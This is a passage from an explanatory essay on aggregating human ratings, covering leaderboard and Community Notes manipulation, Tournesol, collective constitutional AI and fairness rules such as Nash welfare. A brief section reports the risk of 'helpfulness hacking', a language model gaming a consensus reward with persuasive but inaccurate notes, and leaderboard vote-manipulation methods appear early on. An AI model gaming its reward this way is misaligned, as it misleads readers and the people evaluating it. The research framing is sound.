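Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested several kinds of manipulation on about 100,000 votes for 55 models. Each kind could lift some models by 15 to 20 places. A combination lifted one model by 45 places, but only nine models gained more than ten. Gains of two or three places required under 2% of the votes. The number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the dataset, and the same share of the more than five million votes on the main text leaderboard would be about 100,000. The results for dishonest voting assume that the manipulator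 can tell which models wrote the answers.

One extreme rating can move an uncapped average a long way, but no single vote can move a Bradley-Terry score very far in a dataset this large. Many models have nearly equal scores, though, so a small change in score can cause a large change in rank. Fleisig and colleagues found that the models easiest to promote by dishonest voting were those just below a cluster of close rivals. Close rankings can be fragile even without cheating. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) describes a way to search for small sets of votes whose removal would change which models hold the top places, and a handful can be enough.

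Fleisig and colleagues trace the problem to Borda count, under which a model's rank depends on which other models take part. In their data, including or leaving out one company's family of models moved others by up to four places, though chance explains some of this. A manipulator can exploit this dependence by entering extra models. When the researchers tried a variant that gives more weight to wins by highly ranked models, the largest gain from extra entries fell from 15 places to 8. The average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81, so small boosts remained possible. Among Pacific island states, Kiribati has used ordinary Borda count in its elections, and Nauru uses a version that gives lower preferences much less weight. Fleisig and colleagues cite studies that documented successful manipulation in Kiribati and found the same strategies far less effective in Nauru.

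## Rating systems that require broad agreement

Several rating systems guard against one-sided voting with a bridging rule, which accepts content only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it well. The largest is Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter). Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, other contributors rate the notes, and X shows the public only the notes that pass. Meta, TikTok and Google have since introduced similar systems.

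### How Community Notes scores a note

A rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe the core of the algorithm, a method called matrix factorisation that splits each rating into four parts:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

- μ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful.
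- *i<sub>u</sub>* is how much more or less generous rater *u* is than the rest.
- *f<sub>u</sub>f<sub>n</sub>* is the viewpoint term. It is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite ways.
- *i<sub>n</sub>* is the helpfulness left over once the other parts have explained what they can.

The algorithm chooses all these values together so that the predicted ratings are as close as possible to the real ones. It infers the viewpoint numbers from patterns of agreement on past notes, without any data on raters' politics, but in practice the numbers usually correlate with political orientation.

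A penalty on large values keeps the estimates small. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the penalty's weight as 0.15 for the tendencies and 0.03 for the viewpoints. The penalty is therefore smaller when the algorithm attributes a note's support to a shared viewpoint rather than to helpfulness. X shows a note if its helpfulness is above 0.40 and, according to the paper, its viewpoint number is between −0.5 and 0.5.

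Once the raters' values are fixed, scoring a note amounts to drawing a straight line through its ratings, with the raters' viewpoints along the horizontal axis. The slope is the note's viewpoint number. The height of the line at viewpoint zero, minus the raters' general tendency, is its helpfulness. Suppose 90 raters have a viewpoint of −0.5 and ten have +0.5, everyone's general tendency is 0.3, and there is no penalty on large values:

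| Average rating from the 90 | Average rating from the 10 | Average of all ratings | Size of slope | Helpfulness | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.20 | No |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.4 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 | No |

A plain average would rank the first note above the third. Community Notes rejects the first because the ten raters on one side together count as much as the 90 on the other. In this example, helpfulness is an average that gives each side equal weight, and the caution comes from the high threshold and the limit on the slope. A worst-case rule applied to the two sides would score the second and fourth notes equally, since both get 0.6 from their less favourable side, but Community Notes passes only the second.

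The rule also uses each rater's past votes, which a score profile doesn't include, but a mention of the grant still fails. Suppose the 20% of students with low incomes rate the mention "helpful" and the rest rate it "not helpful". If income divides the raters the same way viewpoint does, the mention scores 0.20, like the first note. If low-income students are spread evenly over both sides, the line is flat at 0.2 and the mention scores −0.10. Both scores are too low, and with only three possible ratings, nobody can report that the information's value to them is ten times the burden it puts on anyone else.

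### How many notes the public sees

Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, re-ran X's published code on every rating up to 2 December 2025. The code rated 152,565 of more than 2.2 million notes helpful, about 7%. In Selvam and colleagues' data, which end in January 2025, 7.9% of notes were rated helpful, 4.0% were rated not helpful, and 88.1% still needed more ratings or more agreement. Truong and colleagues cite a peak of 13.1% in March 2024 and a fall to 8.2% by May 2025, and report that Meta publishes about 6% of the notes on its own platforms.

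These figures are snapshots, so they miss notes that were shown and later disappeared. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that this happened to 30.2% of the notes X had displayed. If that rate holds for the whole dataset, roughly one note in ten has been public at some time. The totals also include notes confirming that a post is accurate, which cannot receive helpful status, according to *Fact-check?* (2026). X paused scoring of these notes in March 2022, after raters often objected that the post needed no note, and has kept them from being shown since.

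Many notes stay hidden for lack of ratings, whatever the rule. *Community Notes* (2025), a comparison across languages, found that 10.9% of notes were rated helpful in languages with more than 1,000 notes. Of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, 42 had no helpful notes. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, the algorithm failed to publish only 1.3% of helpful notes when 2,000 honest raters each rated all 2,000 notes. When ratings were as sparse as they are on X, it failed to publish 30 to 40% in the baseline case, and more than 80% when raters differed greatly in generosity. The notes in the simulations with sparse ratings also varied more in quality, so missing ratings may not explain the whole gap.

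Notes on divisive subjects are less likely to be shown and more likely to disappear afterwards. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review, cites a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that X never showed 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election. (Truong and colleagues give the same figure as a share of misleading posts with accurate notes.) The review also cites a 2025 study by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, which found that accurate notes are less likely to reach helpful status the more polarising their subject is. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, notes about politics and health were more likely than others to disappear after being shown, while notes about science and the economy were less likely to.

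In a more recent count, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, examined 189 posts on X with false claims about the November 2026 US midterm elections and found no note on 176 of them, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026). This count is harder to interpret because it does not distinguish posts where raters disagreed about a proposed note from posts where too few people rated one or nobody wrote one.

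Half of the raters may want an accurate note on a divisive subject, but the rule withholds it because the other half does not. Such notes are therefore not quite valid minority outputs. The main calculation does not include the raters' reasons for objecting, good or bad.

### Suppressing notes

Under the worst-case rule, one hostile rater could block any note. Community Notes is much harder to block. Truong and colleagues measured how much harder by running X's published code on simulated data with 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings. The number of ratings per rater followed the real pattern. Because they had set each note's true helpfulness, they could count the algorithm's mistakes.

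Some of the simulated raters marked down helpful notes that leaned one way and rated all the others honestly. When these raters made up about 20% of the total, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes they targeted. The share of all targeted notes published fell from about 20% to about 1%, while notes leaning the other way were hardly affected. When the honest raters were polarised or chose which notes to rate by viewpoint, a dishonest group as small as 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the targeted helpful notes.

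X's algorithm filters out unreliable raters by discarding a person's ratings if fewer than two thirds of them match the final verdicts. In a related test, raters marked down every helpful note without coordinating. The filter removed most of these raters while they were few. Once they made up about 12% of raters, their ratings changed the verdicts that the filter used to check them, so the filter stopped working and the algorithm published no helpful notes.

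In the real dataset that Truong and colleagues used, which has about 1.15 million raters, a random fifth would be about 230,000 accounts. A smaller number of very active accounts might have the same effect, because influence is unevenly spread. Nudo and colleagues found that 20% of raters give about 80% of the ratings, and that the most active tenth are also the most politically one-sided. When they removed the ten most active raters from the data, 4,587 notes lost their helpful status, about 3% of the total. This result measures how much the verdicts depend on those ten people, who had not necessarily done anything wrong.

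### Promoting notes

Selvam and colleagues studied the core algorithm mainly from the other direction. Using real ratings up to January 2025, they calculated how many extra ratings a coordinated group would need to lift a note over the 0.40 threshold. They looked at notes less than two weeks old, because X normally fixes a note's status after that. The two estimates in the table rest on different assumptions about the accounts involved:

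| Notes with a helpfulness score | Liftable with fewer than ten ratings, lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 (rated not helpful) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all that fall short) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

A small group could promote up to 10.7% of the lower-scoring half of notes with fewer than ten ratings. Under the worst-case rule, one honest "not helpful" rating on any of these notes would have blocked it. A bridging rule requires only agreement between the two sides, which a small group can imitate. Some of the lower-scoring notes may, however, be accurate ones that had divided the raters.

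The researchers also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score by tilting the fitted line so that it is higher at viewpoint zero. The rule is therefore not monotone, a fault it shares with the variance penalty.

Four of the researchers work on Community Notes, and X added a defence before they published. The system asks a random sample of contributors to rate a note, then recalculates the note's score from their ratings alone. If the two scores differ by too much, X doesn't show the note. The researchers had estimated that promoting one note would cost about $30, mostly for maintaining accounts. If the sample contained 1% of contributors, a group would need about 100 times as many accounts to have the same effect. The researchers calculated that figure from their cost model rather than from observed attempts.

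The 10.7% figure leaves out safeguards that X already had. X looks for groups of accounts that rate alike, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side. A promoted note also attracts more raters once it is public, and they may vote it back down. The study therefore measures the weakness of the core formula, and the live system should be harder to manipulate.

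The new defence can only withhold notes, so it makes the system more cautious. It cannot get a helpful note shown if a hostile group has marked it down.

### Tournesol's low quantile

Tournesol, a platform run by a Swiss association, comes closer to a textbook risk-averse rule. Its users compare pairs of YouTube videos and report on a scale from −10 to 10 which one they would recommend more widely. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes the software that has turned these comparisons into scores since September 2023. At the time of the paper, more than 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons of more than 35,000 videos.

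Solidago first decides how far to trust each user, based on email addresses and on users vouching for one another, and turns trust into voting rights. It then estimates each user's own score for each video with a relative of the Bradley-Terry formula and puts everyone's scores on a common scale. For each video, the combined score is the number *m* that minimises

$$\frac{m^2}{2L} + \sum_u w_u\,H_\alpha(m, x_u)$$

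Here *x<sub>u</sub>* is user *u*'s score for the video, *w<sub>u</sub>* is that user's voting right, and *H*<sub>α</sub> is a penalty for the distance between *m* and *x<sub>u</sub>*. The constant α sets the quantile, and Tournesol's default is 0.2. At that setting, each score below *m* should pull it down four times as hard as a score above pulls it up, so the forces balance where a fifth of the voting rights lie below *m*. (The paper's printed formula has these strengths the other way round, which would pick the 80th percentile. That is probably a misprint, since the paper explains that a low α favours videos everyone finds good over videos that half the community loves and the other half hates.)

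A score far from *m* pulls on it only slightly harder than one at a moderate distance, so users gain little by exaggerating. The first term pulls *m* towards zero and limits the influence of a few people. With Tournesol's *L* of 0.1, a user with full voting rights can move the combined score by at most 0.1, and at least three people must rate a video before Tournesol can recommend it. However, the paper's simulated test of dishonest users combined scores with a median, so it does not measure the benefits or drawbacks of using the 20th percentile.

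Hoang and colleagues tested the quantile itself on real data, using the 484 videos with at least 100 comparisons from at least ten people. They nearly eliminated the pull towards zero and varied α from 0.1 to 0.8. The videos with "the most negative ranking change" were political or dealt with polarising topics such as eating meat.

The text does not define a negative change, so its direction has to be inferred from the scoring rule. As α rises, a video's score moves from the ratings of its harsher critics towards those of its admirers. This raises a polarising video's score more than that of a video everybody rates alike, so the polarising video should climb the list. A climb from 50th place to 20th is a change of −30, which fits the text's use of "negative". On this reading, Tournesol's low default ranks polarising videos lower than a median would, though the test doesn't show how many of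 them deserved the lower rank.

### Group-aware consensus

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, used a different cautious rule in 2023 to choose principles for training a language model. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how 1,002 American adults proposed rules for a chatbot's behaviour and voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's proposals. Software divided the voters into two opinion groups according to their votes, one nearly twice the size of the other. Each statement *s* then received a group-aware consensus score:

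$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

The score is calculated by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees. If 86% of each of two groups agree, the score is 0.74. If everyone in one group and 72% of the other agree, the average is still 86%, but the score is 0.72. The lowest score in the final list was 0.723, so the first statement would have been included and the second would not. A statement therefore needed the agreement of more than 72% of each group, however small the group was.

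The rule also becomes stricter as the number of groups grows. If each group agrees at a rate of 90%, a statement scores 0.73 with three groups, which passes, but only 0.59 with five.

The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing list of principles. They did not choose the cut-off to reach a particular level of caution. The median score was 0.70, and more than half of the statements fell below the cut-off. The lowest scored 0.04, so at most a fifth of one group agreed with it. Moderators had already removed other statements before scoring. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of doing so.

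The group-aware consensus score counts only agreement, so a "pass" lowers it as much as a "disagree". Suppose someone had proposed that the AI should tell low-income students about grants, and most other people had passed because the matter did not concern them. The statement would fail although nobody objected. The worst-case rule, the most cautious in the earlier sections, would let it through, because a score of zero from people who don't care doesn't block a proposal. Group-aware consensus can therefore be stricter than that rule about proposals that serve a minority.

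Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The public model showed less bias on a test covering nine social dimensions and performed as well as the other on language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the other might refuse. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the consensus score, because it did not include a model trained on principles chosen by a plain average of the same votes.

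### Agreement as a training reward

On X and Tournesol, a cautious rule selects from what people have already written or filmed. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), written by a group that includes Community Notes staff, proposes using such a rule to train a language model to write notes, a method it calls reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different kinds of raters would judge a draft note, and the program would use these predictions to calculate the note's expected helpfulness score, *i<sub>n</sub>*. Training would make the language model more likely to write notes with high expected scores, but people would still do all the real rating.

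The proposal reports no experiment but names two dangers. A model trained this way might settle on a single bland, "optimally inoffensive" style, so the researchers suggest also rewarding notes that are new in style or approach. The model might also learn to write notes that persuade both sides without being accurate, which the researchers call "helpfulness hacking". This is a form of reward hacking, and a bridging rule doesn't protect against it when both sides make the same mistake.

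X now uses a version of the idea. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) describes a note writer based on Grok, xAI's language model. Its developers trained it on Community Notes data to write notes that people will find helpful and to predict whether a note will reach helpful status. Before submitting a draft, the program compares it with the 100 most recent notes that succeeded and the 100 most recent that failed, and drops it if it seems likely to repeat a failure.

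When an automated writer uses past ratings to decide which notes to submit, the agreement rule takes effect before anyone rates the new note. If raters have recently split over accurate notes on a divisive subject, those notes are among the writer's examples of what not to submit. A human contributor can still write such a note and let the raters decide, but an automated writer that correctly predicts their verdict won't submit it, so the note won't appear even among the 88% that are waiting for more ratings.

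## How much caution to use

Most risk-averse rules have a setting, such as the share α in CVaR or the constant *k* in the soft minimum, that cannot be derived from the scores, so someone must choose it. Harsanyi and Rawls faced the same question of how much caution to use when they imagined people choosing a society without knowing their own place in it. Their answers matter whether a developer is cautious about errors, because a score may be wrong, or about people, because an output may help some at the expense of others.

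### Harsanyi, Rawls and Buchak

In 1955, John Harsanyi proved that a few assumptions about rational choice lead to a weighted sum of people's utilities. He assumed that each person ranks gambles by expected utility (the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) and that society does the same. He also assumed that society is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. Society's ranking can then depend only on the members' expected utilities, and because expected utility is linear in probabilities, the ranking must take the form

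$$W(a) = \sum_i w_i\,u_i(a)$$

where *u<sub>i</sub>* is person *i*'s utility and *w<sub>i</sub>* is that person's weight. The theorem does not fix the weights. Harsanyi derived equal weights from a separate argument, in which an impartial observer has the same chance of being each person.

These utilities already include each person's own dislike of risk, so the theorem rules out extra caution about people. Aouad and colleagues cite it as their reason for targeting the population's average utility. But reward models learn from choices between outputs, not between gambles, so their scores may not be the utilities summed in the theorem.

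Expected utility requires the right probabilities, but no extra caution about errors. Suppose one of five reward models gives a response +10 and the other four give it −1. The average of +1.2 treats each model as equally likely to be right. If past checks show that a lone high score is right only 5% of the time, the expected score is 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.45, and a risk-neutral developer rejects the response.

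In a 1975 critique of John Rawls, Harsanyi attacked the maximin principle, another name for the worst-case rule. He imagined someone choosing between a dull, badly paid job in New York, where they live, and a much better one in Chicago that requires a flight. Because the plane might crash, maximin requires the person to stay in New York, however small the risk. The example counts against using the worst-case rule for errors whose probability a developer can estimate. Harsanyi also objected that maximin puts the smallest gain to the worst-off person ahead of any gain to everyone else.

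In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls thought maximin reasonable when the chooser has no sound basis for estimating probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options. He did not recommend it for everyday choices. A request for dangerous instructions comes close to meeting these conditions, because the developer may not know how often the reward models score such answers wrongly, a refusal usually does little harm, and a mistake could be disastrous. A request for a paragraph about a grant does not meet the third condition, because people can accept an irritating paragraph.

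Rawls's principle of protecting the worst-off also differs from a rule that judges an output by its lowest score. He judged people's positions by primary goods, such as rights, income and wealth, and applied the principle to a society's main institutions. By that measure, the low-income students are the worst-off group, so concern for them favours mentioning the grant. A worst-case rule that scores silence as zero for everyone instead protects the high-income students from irritation.

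In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) argues for what she calls relative prioritarianism, a position between Harsanyi's and Rawls's. Everyone's interests matter, but those of relatively worse-off people matter more. She keeps Harsanyi's framework but allows a rational person to give extra weight to worse outcomes. She also relies on the principle that, roughly, someone who does not know another person's attitude to risk should choose cautiously on that person's behalf.

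To apply her rule, list the possible scores from lowest to highest, *u*<sub>1</sub> to *u<sub>n</sub>*. Start with the lowest and add each step up, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of getting at least that far:

$$R(a) = u_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r(P_i)\,(u_i - u_{i-1})$$

Here *P<sub>i</sub>* is the chance of a score of at least *u<sub>i</sub>*, and the function *r* expresses the attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is the average. For a cautious person, *r*(*p*) is lower than *p*. Nebel's *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism* compares a distribution that gives two people 2 each with one that gives them 4 and 0. The averages are equal, but if *r*(*p*) = *p*², the first is worth 2 and the second is worth 1.

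Mentioning the grant is worth −1 + 11 × *r*(0.2). With *r*(*p*) = *p*², this is −0.56, so the assistant leaves the grant out. With the milder *r*(*p*) = *p*<sup>1.25</sup>, it is +0.47, so the assistant mentions it. The assistant stops mentioning the grant when the exponent rises above about 1.49. A person with that exponent would trade a coin toss for 10 points or nothing for about 3.6 certain points. A moderately cautious person could therefore still favor mentioning the grant, whereas an assistant using CVaR would mention it only if the average covered more than 88% of the students.

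Buchak's formula can express caution about errors and about people, but her argument for caution about people treats whose life one will have as a gamble with equal chances. Weithman (2025) argues in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* that this assumption, which comes from Harsanyi, is untenable.

In *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020), Nebel raises a problem that arises when outcomes are uncertain as well as unequal. He argues that Buchak's approach can recommend choices that go against everyone's rational preferences, or that are certain to produce a worse distribution. To see how the second can happen, suppose a developer thinks two reward models are equally likely to be right, and that *r*(*p*) = *p*²:

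| Option | Scores if model 1 is right | Scores if model 2 is right | Value under model 1 | Value under model 2 | Value when pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 for half the students, 10 for the rest | 20 for everyone | 2.5 | 20 | 8.1 |
| Y | 3 for everyone | 20.5 for everyone | 3 | 20.5 | 7.4 |

Y has the better distribution whichever model is right. But if the developer puts all the scores into one profile, X ranks higher, because the students who get 10 are no longer at the top of the list and their gain counts for more. The developer can avoid this by calculating the value under each model and averaging the two. By Harsanyi's theorem, that method can still override a preference that every student shares, if the students rank gambles by expected utility. Even so, the example is a reason not to mix errors and differences between people in one score profile.

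### Nash welfare

Nash welfare adds up the logarithms of people's levels of welfare:

$$N(a) = \sum_z p(z)\,\ln v(a,z)$$

Here *v*(*a*, *z*) is group *z*'s level if the system gives output *a*, and this level must be above zero. A small gain is worth more to someone with a low level than to someone with a high one, so whether the system should mention the grant depends on where the students start. In the table, silence leaves each group at its starting level, and mentioning the grant adds 10 points for low-income students and subtracts one point for the others.

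| Starting levels | Output | Average | Nash welfare | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income 1, others 10 | Mention the grant | 9.4 | 2.24 | 9 |
| | Say nothing | 8.2 | 1.84 | 1 |
| Low-income 10, others 1.5 | Mention the grant | 4.4 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| | Say nothing | 3.2 | 0.78 | 1.5 |

A mention raises the average by 1.2 points in both cases. In the first case, it helps the students who have least. In the second, the other students lose two thirds of the little they have, so a mention lowers Nash welfare.

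Nash welfare belongs to a family of rules that includes the average and the worst case:

$$W_\theta(a) = \left(\sum_z p(z)\,v(a,z)^{1-\theta}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\theta}}$$

The constant θ measures aversion to inequality. The formula gives the average when θ is 0 and approaches the lowest level as θ grows. As θ approaches 1, the formula ranks outputs in the same order as Nash welfare.

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, use Nash welfare to choose one system for several individuals or groups. In their example, half the population values three options at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. Neither averaging nor pooled comparisons can separate the options. Nash welfare and the worst-case rule both choose the middle option, because each of the others has a value of 0 for half the population.

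To keep every level positive, Zhong and colleagues add the same constant to all the parties' rewards. They cannot determine this constant from the data, but they note that changing it can change which system wins. If all the students start at the same level, Nash welfare favours mentioning the grant when that level is above about 3.5 and staying silent when it is lower. As the constant grows, Nash welfare behaves more like the average. The choice of constant therefore affects how cautious Nash welfare is, even though the formula itself has no constant to tune.

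For each party, Zhong and colleagues find a range of rewards that fits the party's comparisons. They then score each candidate system by its Nash welfare under the least favourable rewards in those ranges. As comparisons accumulate, the ranges narrow and this caution about errors fades, but Nash welfare still gives extra weight to parties with low reward levels.

The method requires a label showing which party made each comparison, and its guarantees assume honest answers. If a group exaggerates by multiplying all its levels by ten, the ranking under Nash welfare doesn't change, but claiming a low starting level does change it. If the 20% of raters with a stake in the worthless admissions service claim a starting level of 1 while everyone else is at 10, the recommendation wins just as the grant does.

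### A test in which the rule made no difference

The choice of aggregation rule may matter less when the candidates include a good compromise. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter language model at DeepMind to write statements that small groups could agree on. People in the United Kingdom wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A reward model used each person's written opinion to predict how much they would agree with a statement. For each group, the language model wrote 16 candidate statements, and the program picked the one with the highest predicted welfare.

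Participants preferred the statements chosen by average welfare more than 70% of the time over those from a language model that had only received instructions, and more than 65% of the time over the best opinions written by participants. In a separate experiment, Bakker and colleagues compared welfare functions from the same family and found no reliable difference in a group's average or lowest agreement.

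This result may have arisen because all the candidates were attempts at consensus, so a statement that pleased the group on average seldom left one member badly dissatisfied. The reward model may also have been too inaccurate to tell which candidate would best suit the least satisfied member. In either case, the result doesn't settle what to do about the grant, where the only options are to mention it or leave it out.

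When the researchers secretly withheld some members' opinions from the model, those members were more likely to disagree with the resulting statement. The system therefore needs each person's written opinion, and someone might be able to pull the statement their way by exaggerating their opinion.

### Influence in proportion to numbers

Another intermediate approach gives each group influence in proportion to its size. A random dictatorship, which follows one rater chosen at random, does this exactly. However, a developer cannot reproduce it from anonymous comparisons, because these do not show how many raters rank each output first. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) approximate it in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* with a method called population-proportional alignment.

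The method uses each output's worst result against any single rival. If an output wins only 20% of comparisons against some rival, at most 20% of raters can have it as their first choice. Call this upper limit *m<sub>i</sub>* for output *i*. The system then gives each output with probability

$$\pi_i = \frac{m_i}{\sum_j m_j}$$

If the assistant can only mention the grant or leave it out, the limits are 0.2 and 0.8, so it mentions the grant in 20% of its answers. An assistant strongly optimised against an ordinary reward model would almost never mention it.

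Suppose the assistant can also recommend the worthless admissions service, and that this recommendation, like the grant, wins 20% of comparisons with silence, and wins half of those with the grant. The limits become 0.2 for the grant, 0.2 for the service and 0.8 for silence, for a total of 1.2. The assistant then mentions the grant in 17% of its answers, recommends the service in 17% and says nothing in 67%. Kim and colleagues prove that each output's share of answers is at least 1/1.2, or 83%, of the share of raters who rank it first. This guarantee weakens as the sum of the limits grows. With 20 outputs, no method that uses only pooled comparisons can guarantee more than 10% of a proportional share in every case.

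They also limit what a group can gain by lying about the other outputs. If a share *w* of raters have output *i* as their first choice, then whatever they report, its probability cannot rise above

$$\frac{m_i}{m_i + 1 - w} \le \frac{1 + w}{2}$$

For a group of 20%, the general limit is 60%. In the two-output grant example, the tighter limit on the left is 20%, so the low-income students cannot gain by lying. By contrast, when two outputs are almost tied, a few dishonest raters can switch an ordinary system entirely from one to the other.

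The limit does not protect against people adding new outputs. Suppose someone adds nine paraphrases of the recommendation for the admissions service, and raters are indifferent between the versions. Each of the ten versions still wins 20% of comparisons with silence, so each has a limit of 0.2. If silence is the only other output, the ten versions together get 2/2.8, or 71%, of the probability, although only 20% of raters want any of them. The developer would have to merge paraphrases before applying the formula.

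Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They measured how often its recommendations beat a randomly chosen film, and how much of its proportional share the worst-represented group received:

| Method | Win rate | Lowest fraction of a proportional share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 77.8% | 0% |
| Nash learning | 77.1% | 0% |
| Population-proportional alignment | 59.9% | 48.7% |

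A developer can use a tuning constant to move gradually from the last row towards the first, and so choose the amount of proportionality. On average, one group's manipulation raised the probability of its favourite film by 6.1 percentage points under ordinary RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning, and less than 0.1 under the new method with the constant at 1.

The results for language models were weaker. In a test with ten colours and 1,000 simulated raters, the worst-represented group got 8.8% of its proportional share under the new method and none under DPO. The new method's win rate against the original model was 62%, compared with 86% for DPO. On ordinary prompts, where GPT-4.1 stood in for people who wanted different levels of expertise, the worst-represented group got 14.3% of its share under the new method and 13.2% under DPO.

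The method requires no information about who the raters are. It also doesn't account for how strongly they feel, so it gives the admissions service the same probability as the grant.

### A cap on risk

A developer can also be cautious when choosing among finished responses, without retraining the language model. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, score each candidate response with the soft minimum and define its risk premium as

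$$RP_k(a) = \bar{u}(a) - S_k(a)$$

which is the average score minus the soft minimum. The basic version chooses the response with the highest soft minimum. A second version first excludes every response whose risk premium is above a cap, unless that would exclude them all. A third takes the responses whose soft minimum is close to the best and picks the one that raters disagree about least.

With *k* at 0.1, mentioning the grant has a risk premium of 1.2 − 0.43 = 0.77. The basic version would choose it over silence, but a cap of 0.5 on the premium would exclude it.

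The cap also brings back a flaw of the variance penalty, because an enthusiastic rater can get a response excluded by giving it a very high score. In the earlier comparison, everyone gives output A a 5, while a fifth of people give output B a 10 and the rest give it a 5. With *k* at 1, B has the higher soft minimum, but its risk premium is 0.78, so a cap of 0.5 would exclude it although nobody likes it less than A.

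Zou and colleagues tested the method on prompts from MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, with several human raters per response. One set of raters chose the responses and another evaluated them. The second half of the table covers the 20% of prompts with the most disagreement.

| Selection rule | Average rating | Spread among raters | Worst 10% of prompts | Average rating, disputed prompts | Spread, disputed prompts | Worst 10% of disputed prompts |
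|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 7.56 | 0.67 | 6.73 | 7.62 | 1.00 | 6.10 |
| Soft minimum | 7.84 | 0.60 | 7.36 | 8.18 | 0.74 | 7.43 |
| Soft minimum with cap | 7.83 | 0.58 | 7.46 | 8.11 | 0.65 | 7.35 |
| Close to best, least disagreement | 8.08 | 0.55 | 7.62 | 8.34 | 0.65 | 7.60 |

The improvement was larger on prompts with more disagreement. On the 20% of prompts with the least disagreement, the last rule raised the rating by 0.13 points and tied with the baseline on 80 of 100 prompts. On the 20% with the most disagreement, it raised the rating by 1.04 points, beating the baseline on 51 prompts and losing on four.

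These results support using caution to guard against estimation errors more than using it to protect dissatisfied raters. All the rules chose from the same candidates, so a rule that used the true averages would have had the highest average rating. The cautious rules did better than the baseline, which suggests that the baseline's estimates of the averages were inaccurate and that caution corrected some of the errors. The "worst 10%" columns refer to prompts, not people. A smaller spread may mean that fewer raters were dissatisfied, or that the rule left out responses that a few raters valued highly. The table doesn't show which.

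Most systems don't have several human ratings for every candidate response, so Zou and colleagues instead reword each response and measure how much a reward model's score changes. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human disagreement, which fell to 0.41 after they controlled for average score and response length. Of the 100 prompts that people disagreed about most, 64 were also in the top 100 by this measure. It can flag many disputed prompts, but it measures a reward model's sensitivity to wording and can't identify which people disagree.

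### A set of systems instead of one score

Other researchers avoid combining people's preferences into one score. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues designed Pareto Optimal Preference Learning (POPL) to produce a set of systems that includes a suitable one for each group. The method does not require data on which group each rater belongs to.

They object that distributional preference learning describes each output separately. Suppose there are two groups of equal size. Outputs A and C are each worth 1 to the first group and nothing to the second, while output B is the reverse. All three have the same distribution, with half the scores at 1 and half at 0. But A followed by B gives everyone 1, whereas A followed by C gives the first group 2 and the second nothing. Separate distributions can't show this difference because they don't record whether the same people get nothing each time.

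Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues say this is not a problem when a language model is trained on single answers, where an answer's risk depends only on its own distribution of scores. It matters in tasks with several steps, and it would also matter to a developer who wanted to know whether an assistant repeatedly disappoints the same students.

POPL starts with many random candidate models. To select one, the program shuffles the raters' comparisons and goes through them in order, keeping only the candidates that agree with each comparison. It skips any comparison that none of the remaining candidates agrees with. After selecting several models this way, with a new shuffle each time, the program makes small random changes to them and starts again. Since a different comparison comes first each time, a model that fits a minority's choices can survive some of the rounds. In the grant example, the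 first comparison between a mention and silence would favour the mention in about a fifth of the shuffles.

In one experiment, a simulated agent could reach a goal through either of two doors, and two groups of raters preferred different doors. POPL found a system for each group, while several systems trained by an ordinary method all followed the same group's preference. In simulated robot tasks, where one group wanted slow, safe movements and the other wanted speed, POPL produced better systems for each group and better compromises than the ordinary method.

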